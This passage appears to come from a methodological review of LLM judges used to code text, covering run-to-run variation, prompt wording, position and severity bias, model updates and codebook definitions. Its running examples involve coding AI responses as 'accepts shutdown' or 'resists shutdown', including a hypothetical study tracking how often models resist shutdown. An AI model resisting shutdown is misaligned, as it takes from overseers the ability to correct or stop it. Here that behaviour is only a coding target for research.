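Identical prompts should then give identical outputs, but they often don't. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends very slightly on the order of the additions. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output then builds on that different token.

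Yagubyan suggests this as the likely reason some flips remained at temperature zero, but did not test it. The mean flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still split evenly on one question. If the order of the answers also varied in these runs, that could explain some of the remaining flips.

Norman and colleagues ran all their judges at temperature zero and switched off caching, so that no provider could return a stored answer. On MT-Bench, test-retest alpha ranged from 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B. Even the lowest is far above the 0.563 that Haldar and Hockenmaier found for a larger Qwen 3 model on the same benchmark. Sampling is the obvious explanation, but Norman and colleagues also turned off or limited the models' reasoning before the verdict, and a long chain of sampled reasoning gives two runs more chances to diverge. Their judges'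 mean alpha fell from 0.944 on MT-Bench to 0.913 on JudgeBench, a set of harder comparisons with objectively correct answers.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) estimated how much temperature contributes to inconsistent essay scores, in a pre-registered audit whose hypotheses and analyses were fixed before the data came in. Twelve judges scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times each at a temperature of 0.7, and eleven of them then rescored some of the essays at zero. Temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the judge, and only one judge became fully deterministic at zero. Temperature didn't make judges noticeably stricter or more lenient, as each judge's average score moved by at most 9 points on a scale of 1,000.

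Haldar and Hockenmaier think removing this noise lowers accuracy, because all three judges matched the human labels on summaries slightly less well without sampling. But the losses were between 0.2 and 0.7 percentage points, no bigger than the usual difference between one sampled run and another. A better reason not to rely on temperature zero alone is that it hides close calls. A code that barely beat the alternative looks the same in the table as one that won easily, whereas repeated runs at a higher temperature would split between the two codes when the call was close.

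### The wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt changes the tokens the model works from, which can change the scores behind its answer. When Yagubyan replaced a prompt for pairwise choices with one meant to be equivalent, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions for each of two judges). The new prompt also contained step-by-step instructions, so it differed in more than wording. A few majorities on close questions would probably also have switched by chance.

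Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, made smaller changes. They put typing errors in five words, added three line breaks, or replaced five verbs and adjectives with synonyms. Seven judges then scored summaries, chatbot replies and images at temperature zero.

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues used it to separate the quality of a text from the way a judge uses the scale:

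P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the text's estimated quality, and βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more. The parameter α measures how sharply the judge distinguishes texts just above βₖ from texts just below it, and is unrelated to Krippendorff's α. Each version of the prompt has its own α and β, but a text's θ is the same across versions.

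They then checked how similar in quality texts with the same score were, and how much this similarity changed between versions of the prompt. They accepted a variation of up to 10%. GPT-4o varied by 5% when scoring the relevance of summaries, but by 29% when scoring their coherence. No judge passed both this test and a separate reliability test on every criterion. More detailed instructions generally made judges less sensitive to the edits.

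The threshold, β, is the useful part for coding. A yes-or-no code has only one, such as the point at which a hint of reluctance is enough for *asks for a delay*. Rewording the codebook could move that point even if the researcher's intended definition stayed the same. How far it would move is uncertain, because the measurements come from rating scales.

The audit by Sunkavalli shows that rewording the rubric can also change which judges are stricter than others. When the rubric for the Portuguese essays was paraphrased, the judges' order from most lenient to strictest stayed nearly the same (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.89). For a second set of essays, in English, tau was only 0.56. A researcher who picks a judge for its strictness under one prompt can't assume that it will be as strict relative to other judges under another.

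### The order of the options

A model processes the second of two answers with the first already in its context, and its training may have biased it towards one position. When Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, two judges that were otherwise very repeatable showed the strong position bias described earlier. The table compares them with four other judges, all on pairwise choices from MT-Bench. The last column shows how far each judge's rate of picking the first answer was from 50%.

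| Judge | Test-retest alpha | Verdicts that changed after a swap | Position bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 8.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 2.0 |

Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study but also the strongest position bias. MiniMax M2.7 changed nearly as many verdicts when the answers were swapped, but it had little overall bias, so most of its changes must have cancelled out. Some were probably noise, since it also had the lowest test-retest reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had small position effects, but GPT-5.4, which is slightly newer than either, had a larger bias. The median share of verdicts that changed after a swap rose from about 9%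 on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, so order seems to matter more when comparisons are harder.

A coding prompt usually contains only one response but lists several codes, and a judge could favour the codes near the top of the list. None of these studies shuffled the codes. The closest evidence comes from *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short answers to science questions against lists of ten claims and gave a yes or no for each claim, which is similar to applying several codes to a response. Zhu assembled the answers from prepared sentences, so the correct verdicts were known without human coders.

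The judge was wrong on 4.7% of all verdicts but on 14.4% of those about the first claim in the list. Each list had a fixed order, so the first claims may simply have been harder to judge. Shuffling the codes on a sample of responses would show whether position matters, and it takes little effort.

### Severity

Two judges may rank responses in much the same order and still use different cutoffs. In educational measurement, a rater's general tendency to score high or low is called severity. Sunkavalli found that the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored the Brazilian essays an average of 30 points above the human scores on a 1,000-point scale, while the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. Yet all twelve judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't affect a correlation.

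The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, so they may be a poor standard for deciding which judges are too strict, but the spread between judges doesn't depend on them. Two trained raters also scored each English essay. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while those of the strictest and most lenient of eleven judges differed by 15% to 33%. Because a range across eleven judges will be wider than the gap between two people, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. Severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among judges as among the trained raters.

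These were scores, but severe scoring produces wrong labels once a cut-off is applied. If an essay needed 600 points to pass, 56% of all the essays would have passed on their human scores but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite as the judge. A yes-or-no code also has a cut-off, even if nobody writes it down, because the judge has to decide how much evidence is enough.

In the checklist task, Claude Haiku 4.5 was too lenient. It accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. These errors don't cancel out when a researcher counts codes. At these rates, the model would assign a code to about 19% of responses when it really applies to 10%. The checklist answers repeated the claims word for word, so real responses could well produce more errors of both kinds.

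### Halo

When a judge gives several scores to one response, its general impression of the response can affect all of them. This is called the halo effect. For example, a well-written essay may get a higher mark for its argument than the argument deserves. In coding, a judge that has found a response defiant might mark *defers to the operator* as absent too quickly, or read a neutral sentence as a threat.

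Good responses often do well on several criteria, so correlated scores alone are not evidence of halo. Sunkavalli first removed the part of each score predicted by the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty, then measured the correlation between the remainders. In the pre-registered comparison, judges appeared to show more halo than trained people, but the judges had scored the Brazilian essays and the people the English ones. When both scored the same English essays, the result reversed. On one set, the judges' median was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli ran this second comparison only after seeing the first result, and regards the question as open.

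When six judges scored the same essays again with a separate request for each criterion, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six. This supports asking about codes one at a time, as Chew and colleagues did, although the gain may differ for yes-or-no codes and the number of requests grows with the number of codes.

Zhu found a related pattern in the checklist task, where the judge gave all ten verdicts at once. Errors clustered in particular answers more than they would have if they were independent, and three of the 13 questions accounted for 46 of the 85 errors. A halo effect could produce this pattern, as could a few questions with confusing claims.

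### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge may favour text written by its own model or a closely related one. A plausible reason is that a model assigns higher probability to text in its own style and might treat that as a sign of quality.

Yagubyan's pairwise study may show a judge favouring its own answers. Each pair had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its own answers won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan attributes this mainly to a bias towards the first position, but acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of it. The experiment included no answers from other model families, so it can't separate the two biases.

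How much this matters for coding is unknown. The risk is greatest in studies of model behaviour, where a judge from one company may code responses from both that company's models and its competitors' models. It might code an evasive answer more leniently when the style is familiar. Parikh hid the models' names from the judges, which removes the most obvious cue but leaves the style. Comparing the judge's codes with human codes separately for each model family would show whether its errors favour models from its own family.

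### A new version of the model

Researchers often use a judge that runs on a company's servers, and the company may update or withdraw it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays.

| Older and newer judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 |
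| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied, even within one company. If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its pupils' essays would have appeared to get much worse. Sunkavalli could not separate changes in the models from changes in the software and hardware that ran them. Claude Sonnet 4 also became unavailable before the audit could use it to score the English essays.

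A study that codes responses in several rounds, such as one tracking how often new models resist shutdown, faces the same risk. If the judge changes between rounds, a new threshold for *resists shutdown* could look like a change in the models' behaviour. Researchers can check for this by having both versions of the judge code the same responses. In Sunkavalli's tests, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, while the smallest shift took about 100. Yes-or-no codes carry less information than scores out of 1,000, so checking them would probably take a larger sample.

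### Why averaging repeats does not remove bias

Suppose that a judge's score is the right score plus a constant bias B and some random noise with variance σ². If a researcher averages k runs, the expected squared error is

B² + σ² / k

Averaging more runs reduces the random variation in a judge's scores but not its bias. In Sunkavalli's audit, repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points, averaged over the judges. Averaging three runs reduces that to 25 points, and averaging 100 would reduce it to about 4. Even then, Sonnet 4.6 would score the essays 189 points below the human scores.

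Reports on reliability can miss this because their formulas leave the bias out. Sunkavalli also calculated an index of dependability,

φ(k) = σ²(essays) / (σ²(essays) + σ²(repeats) / k)

which compares real differences between essays with the noise between repeats. Nine of the twelve judges reached the usual standard of 0.80 with one run, and the other three with two. But when Sunkavalli measured accuracy on four sets of English essays, even the best judge's error was larger than the typical difference between two trained raters on three of them.

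A majority vote on codes has the same limit. If a judge gives the right code to a response 60% of the time, the majority of 11 independent runs will be right about 75% of the time. At 40%, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, so voting makes the result worse. On the summary task, a majority vote over three runs improved the judges' accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. The best judge, Qwen 3, went from 79.4% to 80.6%, so most of its errors recurred across runs.

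Yagubyan calculated how many runs a judge needs for its majority verdict to become stable. On average, the majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 with a probability of 95%, while a single run matched it 86.6% of the time. These figures are useful for planning, but they measure agreement with the judge's own majority, so they don't show whether the verdict is correct.

Combining different judges can help more, because a strict judge and a lenient one partly offset each other. This fails when the judges are biased in the same direction. On all four sets of the English essays, all eleven judges were stricter than the trained raters, so the average of their scores would still have been too low by about 19% of the scale.

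### When a reliability figure describes the responses

Some statistics seem to offer a way to check a judge without repeated runs or human labels. One of them is KR-20, which test designers use to see whether the questions in a test measure the same thing:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

K is the number of yes-or-no items, pⱼ is the share of responses with a yes on item j, and s² is the variance of the total number of yeses per response. The value is high when some responses have many yeses and others have few.

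Zhu calculated KR-20 for the science checklists, using the 180 answers for which the judge's output was readable. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no errors. The second value depends only on how Zhu built the answers. Each claim was present in about 55% of them, so the ten terms pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) add up to about 2.5, and the variance of the totals was about 4.7. That gives 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.7), or roughly 0.52.

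The near-perfect match was partly luck. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the real errors clustered within answers, which raised it again. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in how many claims they contained. If every answer has the same chance of containing each claim, so that the totals differ only by luck, even a perfect judge will get a value near zero. Zhu tested only one judge, on artificial answers, but the effect of variation between answers follows from the KR-20 formula.

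Zhu makes a similar objection to the separate reliability test in Choi and colleagues, who take a value below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to act as a judge. Their measure also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. In their results, all seven judges scored between 0.34 and 0.53 on whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. When seven different models all fall below the threshold on the same yes-or-no question, the cause may well be the replies or the two-point scale.

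According to Zhu, a researcher needs either reference labels or results from several wordings of the prompt to describe the judge itself. With reference labels, the most informative figures are how often the judge marks each code when it is absent and how often it misses that code when it is present. In the science task, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so a researcher would have known which lines to rewrite first.

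## Does a judge need definitions, or are label names enough?

A judge given only the label *accepts shutdown* can still code responses, because it learned in training roughly what people mean by accepting something. For an answer like "Yes, go ahead and switch me off", the everyday meaning and the study's definition lead to the same code. But the codebook doesn't count conditional acceptance as acceptance, and a judge that hasn't seen that rule could easily code "I'll shut down once the report is finished" as *accepts shutdown*.

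*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) calls the everyday meaning of a term its background concept. A judge may rely on this meaning because the prompt contains no full definition, or because the judge makes little use of the definition it has. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) compares four codebooks that define "protest", three of which show how much the definitions differ.

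| | ACLED | CAMEO | Crowd Counting Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by protesters | excluded | a subclass of protest | included |
| Protest by one person | excluded; at least three needed | implicitly included | included |
| Labour strikes | excluded | a subclass of protest | not coded |
| Online protests | excluded | not mentioned | included |

The right code for a report of angry young people smashing shop windows depends on the codebook. Human coders tend to ask whether strikes count or how many people must be present, so the researcher has to decide. A language model usually returns a plausible label without asking, which Halterman and Keith call silent failure.

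### How much do definitions improve the coding?

In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) code what one political actor does to another in news reports. Given only the names of 15 categories, the models averaged a macro F1 of 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and adding examples and rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. But when the same predictions were reduced to cooperation or conflict, the models scored 0.893 with names alone and only 0.914 with the full codebook.

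The finer categories depend on distinctions that their names don't convey. In this codebook, announcing a hunger strike is a threat, holding one is a protest, and ending one is yielding. Reports of all three events would mention a hunger strike, so a judge that matches the text to the word "protest" will mislabel two of them.

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) tested newer models with three codebooks from experimental economics. With the first, the models decided whether a message in a public goods game, where players contribute to a shared pot, was a promise or empty talk. With the other two, they estimated the level of strategic reasoning behind a message, from 0 to 3 in a voting game and from 0 to 5 in a set of coordination games. A level-1 player responds to opponents who don't think strategically, a level-2 player responds to level-1 opponents, and so on. Çelebi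 and Penczynski expected models to know what a promise is but to need instructions for the levels.

They varied the parts of each codebook separately. The rules for assigning categories appeared in full or as a single sentence. The description of the game appeared in full, in one of two shortened versions, or not at all. For the reasoning tasks, the theory behind the reasoning levels varied in the same four ways. This gave 8 prompts for promises and 32 for each reasoning task. In further runs, they added the codebooks' worked examples or changed the presentation. Altogether, they sent about 703,000 requests to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models.

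The table shows how often the most accurate model, GPT 5.4, and the small Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the human labels.

| Task and judge | One-line description | Full codebook text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises, GPT 5.4 | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% |
| Promises, Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% | 63.3% | 78.5% |
| Reasoning in the voting game, GPT 5.4 | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Reasoning in the voting game, Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.1% | 70.8% | 82.8% |
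| Reasoning in the coordination games, GPT 5.4 | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| Reasoning in the coordination games, Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.8% | 64.4% | 68.2% |

Çelebi and Penczynski conclude that copying a codebook into the prompt with little change produces 82% to 88% agreement with people. That range is for GPT 5.4, which scored highest on each task; across all four models, agreement ranged from 68% to 88%. The standard prompts left out payment details and software instructions, but GPT 5.4 did about as well when they were included.

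For the reasoning tasks, the rules for assigning categories mattered most. When the prompt included only a one-line version of the rules, adding the theory made up for part of the loss, and describing the game helped mainly when the theory was also included. When the prompt included the full rules, neither the theory nor the game description helped the larger models much.

The full text barely changed GPT 5.4's accuracy on the promise task, but 21 worked examples then raised it by 14 percentage points. Çelebi and Penczynski interpret the first result as a case where a name is enough. But since the examples helped so much, the study's meaning of "promise" evidently differed slightly from the everyday one, in a way the written definition didn't get across. On the reasoning tasks, examples also helped a great deal when the prompt was otherwise one line long, but added little to the full text.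 Those codebooks had fewer examples per category, which may explain part of the contrast.

These percentages cover only messages that two human coders had independently labelled the same way. On the promise task, the two coders' alpha was just 0.48 before they resolved their disagreements, so a fair number of messages probably dropped out. Those would have been the borderline messages, where a definition should matter most, and the experiment didn't test how a judge handles them. Çelebi and Penczynski also describe their material as a best case, since the players wrote within fixed rules and the codebooks are based on formal theory. Tweets or interviews could be harder to code even with good definitions.

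### What wording, formatting and reasoning add

When the prompt contained the full codebook text, the way that text was presented made little difference to accuracy. Çelebi and Penczynski compared their usual layout with four others, such as plain text without headings. For each model, at most one of 12 comparisons was statistically significant. Qwen 3.5 9B was more sensitive to layout with one-line prompts, but four of the changes raised its accuracy and two lowered it. Telling a model to act as a behavioural economist never made a significant difference by itself when the full text was present. Translating the prompt into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt had no examples.

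Reasoning before answering didn't reliably make up for missing definitions. A model can reason at length about a message without working out which definition the researcher chose. With one-line prompts, reasoning raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 9.5 points on promises and 19.7 on the coordination games, but lowered it by 11.5 on the voting game. With the full text, reasoning changed GPT 5.4's accuracy by at most 1.2 points, but the three other models gained 6 to 10 points on promises. Marston and colleagues also found that reasoning greatly helped some models code refugee interviews from a full codebook, so it may help when a response is long and contains several candidate codes.

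Equal accuracy can also hide changes in individual labels. Çelebi and Penczynski tested whether one prompt was right more often than another, and their test doesn't detect changes that cancel out. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their richest codebook, accuracy stayed almost the same, at 0.619 before and 0.625 after, but 21.2% of the labels changed. This is more direct evidence about coding than the experiments that swapped two answers, although it comes only from small models. A researcher who compares subgroups could get different results from two orders that look equally accurate overall.

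### Does the judge follow the definitions?

A judge could do better with a full codebook and still rely largely on the names of the codes. Halterman and Keith tested this in *Codebook LLMs* by changing the codebook in ways that should predictably affect a judge that follows it. They mainly used news reports about political violence in Pakistan, with 12 categories such as riot and assassination.

One test replaced the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1 and kept the definitions. Another swapped the names around, so that the definition of a riot might appear under the name of a different category. A judge that follows the definitions should return whichever name is now attached to the definition that fits the document. A further test of exclusion rules added a note that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into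 the document. The judge should reject the category only when both the rule and the sentence are present.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B could match a definition copied from the codebook to its label, but they did poorly on the elephant test and were less accurate when the label names were neutral or swapped. Halterman and Keith also read some of Mistral's answers and found that, in a separate set of party manifestos, it had put support for education spending under welfare, although the codebook explicitly excludes education from that label. It labeled a news report about a demonstration *rally*, apparently because the word appeared in the first sentence.

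He and colleagues repeated the renaming tests with political events. Models given short definitions scored a weighted F1 (an average across categories that counts common ones more) of 0.57 with neutral names and 0.11 with swapped names. The neutral-name result suggests that small models can use definitions when no familiar name conflicts with them. The swapped-name result is harder to interpret because the prompt's instructions and output examples still used the original names, so the prompt contradicted itself. He and colleagues didn't give the altered codebooks to human coders, who might also have struggled with them.

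Renaming seems to matter less for some larger models. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) replaced the category names in a codebook about political credit with anonymous labels, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy hardly changed. None of these studies ran the swapped-name test on a frontier model from 2026, so they can't show how strongly familiar names influence the best current judges.

A model can keep its prior understanding of a label even when the name isn't misleading. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied nine models that labelled toxic content, which datasets define differently. Some require an attack on a person's identity, while others include any disruptive behaviour in a game. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar the explanation was to each dataset's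 definition. Within a dataset, models with a closer match tended to label more accurately (partial correlation 0.41). Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts showed no such positive relationship with accuracy.

Casanova and colleagues then found that definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvement corrected just 34.8% of the errors that models made when given only the name of the task. Errors made with high stated confidence were especially persistent. The net gain may be smaller, because new instructions can also turn correct labels into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors may also be mistakes in the human labels. Still, the result suggests that a definition in the prompt may not override the meaning a model learned in training. When the researchers supplied a definition from the wrong dataset, the labels shifted but the models' stated confidence didn't fall, so low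 confidence is a poor way to detect a mismatched definition.

### When the written definition is incomplete

Halterman and Keith distinguish scoring errors, in which a coder misapplies a clear rule, from conceptualisation errors, in which the codebook doesn't fully specify what the researcher wants to measure. A better judge makes fewer scoring errors, but it can't follow rules that the codebook leaves out.

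They simulated a study in which peaceful protests raise an outcome by 1 and violent events lower it by 5. The researcher wants the effect of peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, so even a perfect coder also labels violent events as protests. Suppose, as an invented illustration, that there are two peaceful protests for every violent event. The average effect of everything labelled "protest" would then be

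(2 × 1 + 1 × (−5)) / 3 = −1

and the researcher would conclude that peaceful protests have the opposite of their true effect.

In the simulation, estimates from the incomplete codebook were biased whether the judge made errors on 20% of documents or none. They stayed biased after a statistical correction based on 1,000 expert labels, because the experts had used the same codebook and labelled violent events the same way. The correction worked when the codebook was complete. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, and no real texts or language models were involved. The simulation shows how the bias arises but doesn't measure how common or large it is in published studies.

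Halterman and Keith suggest that if a codebook is complete, two experts who work separately and use only the codebook should agree almost perfectly. The codebook about political credit, which sorts statements about European summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description, appears to fail this test. Tai and Li report that the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who worked from the released text reached only about 0.43. The two groups may also have differed in skill, but Tai and Li give a plausible explanation, which is that the trained coders had settled some questions in ways the document doesn't fully record. Like the independent coders, a judge has only the text.

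Tai and Li developed an audit to find such gaps before a study begins. A judge codes a development sample, and the researcher identifies the categories with the most serious errors and the categories the judge confuses them with. The researcher then reads five to ten documents for each error pattern to decide where the problem lies.

| What the researcher finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The written rule clearly supports the human label | The judge made an error; the codebook stays as it is |
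| The rule supports the judge's label, or similar documents have different human labels | The reference labels need another look |
| The rule is vague or contradictory, but the existing definition shows how to clarify it | The researcher rewrites the entry |
| Only a new rule could settle the case | Experts must decide what the concept covers |

Finally, the judge codes a fresh sample with the old and new codebooks. One entry in the summit codebook classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as description, while guidance elsewhere allowed them to be coded as claiming or sharing credit. After Tai and Li resolved the contradiction, macro F1 on the fresh sample rose from 0.651 to 0.679.

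Tai and Li also audited the codebook for violence in Pakistan, where the leftover category *other* had the lowest F1. Its entry mostly explained what didn't belong there, and a neighbouring entry let coders treat any body with bullet wounds as an assassination. They specified when *other* applies and required evidence that the killers had singled out the victim before coding an assassination. F1 for *other* rose from 0.429 to 0.535 on the fresh sample, so some of judges' trouble with leftover categories comes from poor definitions. The judge also missed more than half of government attacks on civilians, but Tai and Li didn't change the codebook for these. Human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of soldiers destroying suspected militants' houses, and no rewording could match both.

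These gains show that Llama 3.3 70B reproduced the human labels better, not that the new rules are closer to the intended concept. Tai and Li didn't ask human coders to apply the revised codebooks. Nakamura and colleagues had human coders apply one rewritten codebook in the political science tasks, and human agreement rose sharply.

### Can longer instructions make a judge worse?

Several results support the objection that longer instructions can confuse a weak model. Two older 7B models did worse with the codebook that Nakamura and colleagues had rewritten. In the voting game, the smaller models in Çelebi and Penczynski did best with the full rules for assigning categories but little or no background. When Halterman and Keith removed parts of the codebook for violence in Pakistan, Mistral 7B scored a weighted F1 of 0.29 with label names alone and 0.20 with names and definitions. The larger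 Qwen 3.5 397B also fell, from 70.5% to 66.2% on promises, when the full text replaced the one-line description.

However, these results don't make bare names the better choice. Mistral's F1 was 0.53 with the complete codebook, so the problem seems to have been giving it definitions without the examples and clarifications. Qwen 3.5 397B reached 86.7% when the prompt also contained examples. In the tests by He and colleagues, the longest codebook gave the best average results for all four small models, though for one of them the gain over short definitions was barely distinguishable from zero. The models did worse when given only the entries that seemed relevant to each report than when given all of them (0.588 compared with 0.633).

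Cutting a codebook can also remove information that a judge needs to choose between categories, because when categories are mutually exclusive, each definition depends partly on the others. Halterman and Keith tried shortening the prompt by asking about one category at a time and saw no improvement in early tests. For example, a judge might label a drone strike as an assassination if it can't see the separate category for assassinations by drone.

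With a small judge, it therefore makes sense to cut background material first and category rules and examples last. If accuracy is still poor, a stronger model or further training may help more than shorter instructions. After Halterman and Keith trained Mistral 7B on about 21,000 hand-coded reports, its F1 on the violence categories rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

Any new wording also needs to be tested on the judge that will do the coding. Tai and Li wrote one clarification to fix errors by Gemma 4 31B. It raised Gemma's F1 for the shared credit category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029.

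## Is coding more reliable when the judge must give quotes and reasons?

If a judge returns only a label, the researcher has to guess how it applied the rules, even when its codebook is complete, and many users want more than that. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026) draws four design goals from 118 papers on automated coding, including that a system should give reasons and evidence for its codes.

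There is fairly good evidence that quotes and reasons make a judge's mistakes easier for people to find. But there is little evidence that they make the labels more accurate or more repeatable, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

### The case against a bare label

Suppose a judge codes 100 answers about being shut down and matches the human coders on 90. Suppose also that the models that accept shutdown are nearly always polite, and the models that resist are usually curt. A judge that went by tone alone could reach the same 90% agreement. If the next model in the study refuses politely, this judge will code its refusals as *accepts shutdown*, and researchers won't be able to detect the error from the earlier agreement figure or the new labels.

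Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, calls it a shortcut when the judge relies on features of the text that tend to accompany the concept, rather than on the concept itself. One of Pita's examples is an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The models relied on how many words the two sentences shared, because a sentence often follows from another when they share most of their words. On test pairs for which this shortcut gave the wrong answer, the models were right less than 10% of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time.

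Comparing a judge's labels with human codes won't reveal a shortcut that the human coders also take. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored transcripts of speed dates for romantic attraction. ChatGPT's scores correlated at 0.21 to 0.35 with the raters' scores, but only at about 0.12 with whether the daters went on to exchange contact details. According to Pita, both ChatGPT and the raters had treated negative phrases as signs of rejection, although in these conversations such phrases weakly predicted attraction.

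A bare label also makes it hard to tell why a judge and a human coder disagree. If the judge writes *resists shutdown* where the human coder wrote *accepts shutdown*, the judge may have misread a sentence, misunderstood the rule, or noticed something the human coder missed. Each calls for a different fix, but the labels are the same in all three cases.

This is a strong argument, but it concerns validity rather than reliability. Pita accepts that language models often agree with human coders, sometimes as closely as experts agree with one another, but objects that agreement can't show whether a judge tested for the concept. So the paper doesn't support the claim that bare labels are unreliable. The experiment on sentence pairs used much older models and a simpler task, and Pita presents it as evidence that shortcuts exist, not as a measure of how common they are in coding. Pita also doesn't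 think asking for a reason solves the problem, because a judge can give good reasons for a code without having used them.

### Reasons before the label and reasons after it

Each token a language model writes can depend only on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the output format puts the code before the reason, the reason can only explain a code the model has already written. The instruction to give a reason might still have a small effect on the code, since it is part of the prompt. If the reason comes first, the model picks the code with its own analysis in the context, which is the idea behind chain-of-thought prompting.

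Researchers who hope that asking for a reason will improve the labels therefore have to ask for it before the label. If they only want a reason they can check, either order works. Many newer models work through a problem before they write any visible output, so a hidden analysis may have shaped the label even when the stated reason comes after it.

### Do reasons make labels more accurate?

In an early test, *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) adapted a codebook for a GPT model. The codebook covered how news stories refer to the sociologist and civil rights activist W. E. B. Du Bois. The model's codes matched the human codes substantially better when it had to explain its decisions. The gain may be smaller for many models of 2026, because they reason before answering without being told to, which models at that time usually did not do.

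*Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. GPT-4.1 coded 60 interviews with middle-school mathematics teachers, scoring each of four mathematical themes 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial evidence or 2 for explicit evidence. The reference was the consensus of two experts.

Tang and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt. One contained the rubric and some examples. The other also told the model to work in four steps: find the relevant text, compare it with the definition, judge how strong the evidence is, and then choose a score. They tried both versions with an early prompt and with a prompt they had refined on separate interviews.

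| Prompt | Raw agreement | Kappa | Interviews with all four scores correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined, without reasoning steps | 76% | 0.49 | 20 of 60 |
| Refined, with reasoning steps | 80% | 0.60 | 28 of 60 |
| Early, without reasoning steps | 69% | 0.43 | 17 of 60 |
| Early, with reasoning steps | 63% | 0.36 | 16 of 60 |

The steps helped when the instructions were good and did some harm when they weren't. This may be because reasoning makes a model apply its interpretation of the rubric more thoroughly, even when that interpretation is wrong. Çelebi and Penczynski's experiments partly fit this explanation, since reasoning from a one-line prompt made GPT 5.4 less accurate on one of their three tasks.

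The gain also differed between themes. Kappa rose from 0.24 to 0.39 on *quantity*, where agreement was poor. There was no improvement on *covariance*, which is about two quantities that change together, but the model already agreed with the experts on 93% of the interviews for that theme, so it had little room to improve.

These differences are small and come from one model and one rubric. The overall rise from 76% to 80% is about ten scores out of 240, and Tang and colleagues report no significance tests and call the comparison descriptive. Their four steps also combine finding evidence with reasoning about it, so we can't tell from the results which of the two helped.

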